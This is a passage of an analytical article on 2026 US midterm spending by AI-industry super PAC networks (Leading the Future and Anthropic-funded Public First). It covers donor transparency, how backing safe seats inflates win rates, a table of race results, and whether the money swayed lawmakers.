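Public First began a few months after LTF to counter it. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that if Congress adopted a "comprehensive federal approach", overriding them would be a natural part of it.

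Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. According to WYSU, the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and it warned that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing more regulation. It also ruled out using the gift to influence federal elections.

Rogelberg's headline about a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI is misleading if readers take it to mean that the companies paid for the advertisements. No public record shows OpenAI giving LTF anything, and Public First could not legitimately use Anthropic's $20 million for Bores. The gift may still have helped indirectly, because if Anthropic's money pays for policy work and public education, Public First can spend more of its other donations on elections.

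Those other donations are the weakest part of Public First's record. Before the primary, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic. Public First Action would not name those donors. Six individuals had given directly to the super PACs, which had to name them. The unnamed share may have grown since, because Public First later spent about $15 million on Bores alone.

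LTF is more transparent about its funding because its super PACs disclose their donors. Build American AI, which is part of LTF's network, does not. But Transformer noted that Build American AI is not the network's main tool for influencing elections, whereas Public First Action was sending undisclosed money straight to super PACs.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the group's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is common in Washington, but it is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

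### The general election

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). LTF accounted for $7.4 million of the general-election spending. Sledge also found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending over the cycle had gone to contested general-election races.

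Public First's spokesperson said at the time that LTF was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were "walking away". Public First's own network had spent $1.1 million on the general election, about a seventh of LTF's total.

LTF spent about $10 million in total on the general election, most of it in safe seats. The only competitive race where it spent heavily was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts LTF's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed now puts it at $5.2 million. Some of that money was spent on her primary runoff, so it isn't part of the general-election total.

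Republicans lost almost everywhere in 2026, so Graham might have been defeated with or without LTF's help. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. They even won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Public First nonetheless treated the results as a rejection of AI money, calling them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

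In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, a clear defeat for the industry, but people who vote against a data centre near their homes may not choose a senator on the same basis.

LTF ended the election with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. Citation Needed's tracker shows no cash remaining, but its data is probably incomplete, because the network had reported $34 million shortly before the election.

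### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Fox News reported that LTF claimed early wins while the primaries were still under way. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost, and the other two had not yet faced voters. Bores's defeat was another success for LTF.

A high win rate can mean very little. If a committee spends $100,000 on each of 19 candidates who are certain to win and $5 million on one who loses a close race, it wins 95 percent of its races even though more than 70 percent of its money went to the losing candidate.

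A spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that LTF copied, claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

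The same caution applies to LTF, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents usually win. But a safe seat can still have a close primary. According to Fox News, LTF pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts. The primary normally decides who represents such a district, so outside money can matter a great deal. A fair assessment would count how many of LTF's candidates faced a serious opponent in the primary or the general election.

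White's best-known totals do not measure LTF's success, because they combine AI with cryptocurrency. The two industries' super PACs spent about $250 million, of which AI accounted for $79 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, as of the morning after the election, the industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so most of the $74.7 million was not LTF's.

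The AI money in those results also came from groups that disagree with one another. The table shows which AI group paid and leaves out cryptocurrency spending.

| Race | AI group | What it paid for | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | LTF | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | LTF | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Lost |
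| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | She lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | He lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |

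Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside both main networks. A candidate's party predicts these results better than their AI backers do. Every Republican in the table lost, whichever AI group had supported them. Public First and Guardrails did well where they opposed a Republican, and Public First did badly in Alabama, where it had supported one.

A month before the general election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was "clearly not working". Charles reported the remark on October 5, under a headline that recast it as an admission that the spending had "flopped massively". Altman was probably right about public opinion, which had moved against the industry while it was spending tens of millions of dollars, but he cannot have been judging the election results. The news that Greg Brockman had dropped his second gift to LTF was only days old, which also gave Altman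 a reason to speak up.

### Whether the money influenced lawmakers instead

LTF could gain influence whether or not it won its most competitive race. Sledge suggested on a podcast that LTF may support candidates in safe seats "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as a majority that can pass one. LTF spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and almost as much on Joseph Morelle, both New York Democrats, which gives each some reason to listen to LTF.

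After Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. People usually cite this as evidence that such spending works, but Trump's administration and many Republicans also wanted the law, so it is hard to know how much Fairshake contributed.

The RAISE Act is the most plausible case of LTF influencing a law. Before the act took effect, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. LTF was already attacking Bores when she did this, so the timing is consistent with influence. But the changes also brought the act closer to California's law, which Hochul may have wanted for other reasons. No published evidence connects her decision to LTF's money.

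LTF has achieved less in Congress, where every Republican attempt to override state AI laws has failed. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". According to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), the Democratic victory has since upended those plans. Hashim now thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely. LTF's money did not cause the Democratic victory, but LTF is now further from its main goal than when the Brockmans donated.

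The threat of attack has also lost some of its force. A person familiar with LTF's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to repeat its attack on Bores. Several candidates seem to have reached the same conclusion. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, criticised AI super PACs by name and won his race for the state senate in June, even though the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. In the autumn, Sledge saw candidates competing to look tougher on AI than their opponents.

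In one poll, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC, Bot Mutiny reports. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, though, and respondents may not vote on this issue. In other research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to Rogelberg.

The best evidence will come from votes in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. If Democrats whom LTF supported are more willing to override state laws than similar Democrats it ignored, the money may have had an effect, or LTF may have chosen people who already agreed with it.

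### What the Brockmans' share bought

LTF put the Brockmans' $25 million in the same account as everyone else's money, so even a complete list of its successes would not show what their donations achieved. Assigning them a third of all its spending, including about $2.7 million of the campaign against Bores, would not show what LTF would have done without them.

LTF's network raised just under $76 million and had just over $20 million left at the end, so it spent about $56 million. Without the Brockmans' donations, it would have had about $51 million. If nothing else had changed, that would have covered all but about $5 million of its spending, which is roughly what it spent supporting Graham.

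However, other things that election results don't show would probably have changed. Andreessen Horowitz might have given more to make up the difference, or less if it had been the only large backer. LTF would have found it harder to advertise a $100 million fund, and politicians might have feared it less.

Election results are an even worse measure of what the couple's gift to MAGA Inc. achieved, because Trump was not on the ballot and any return on the gift would depend mainly on White House decisions.

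The LTF gift also helped motivate donations to the group's opponents, an effect the group leaves out of its accounts. When Transformer asked Cohen why he had given $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, he replied that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). Brockman's donation was also one of Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe's reasons for giving to Guardrails. Any estimate of what the Brockmans' money achieved would have to subtract the effect of the opposing donations it prompted.
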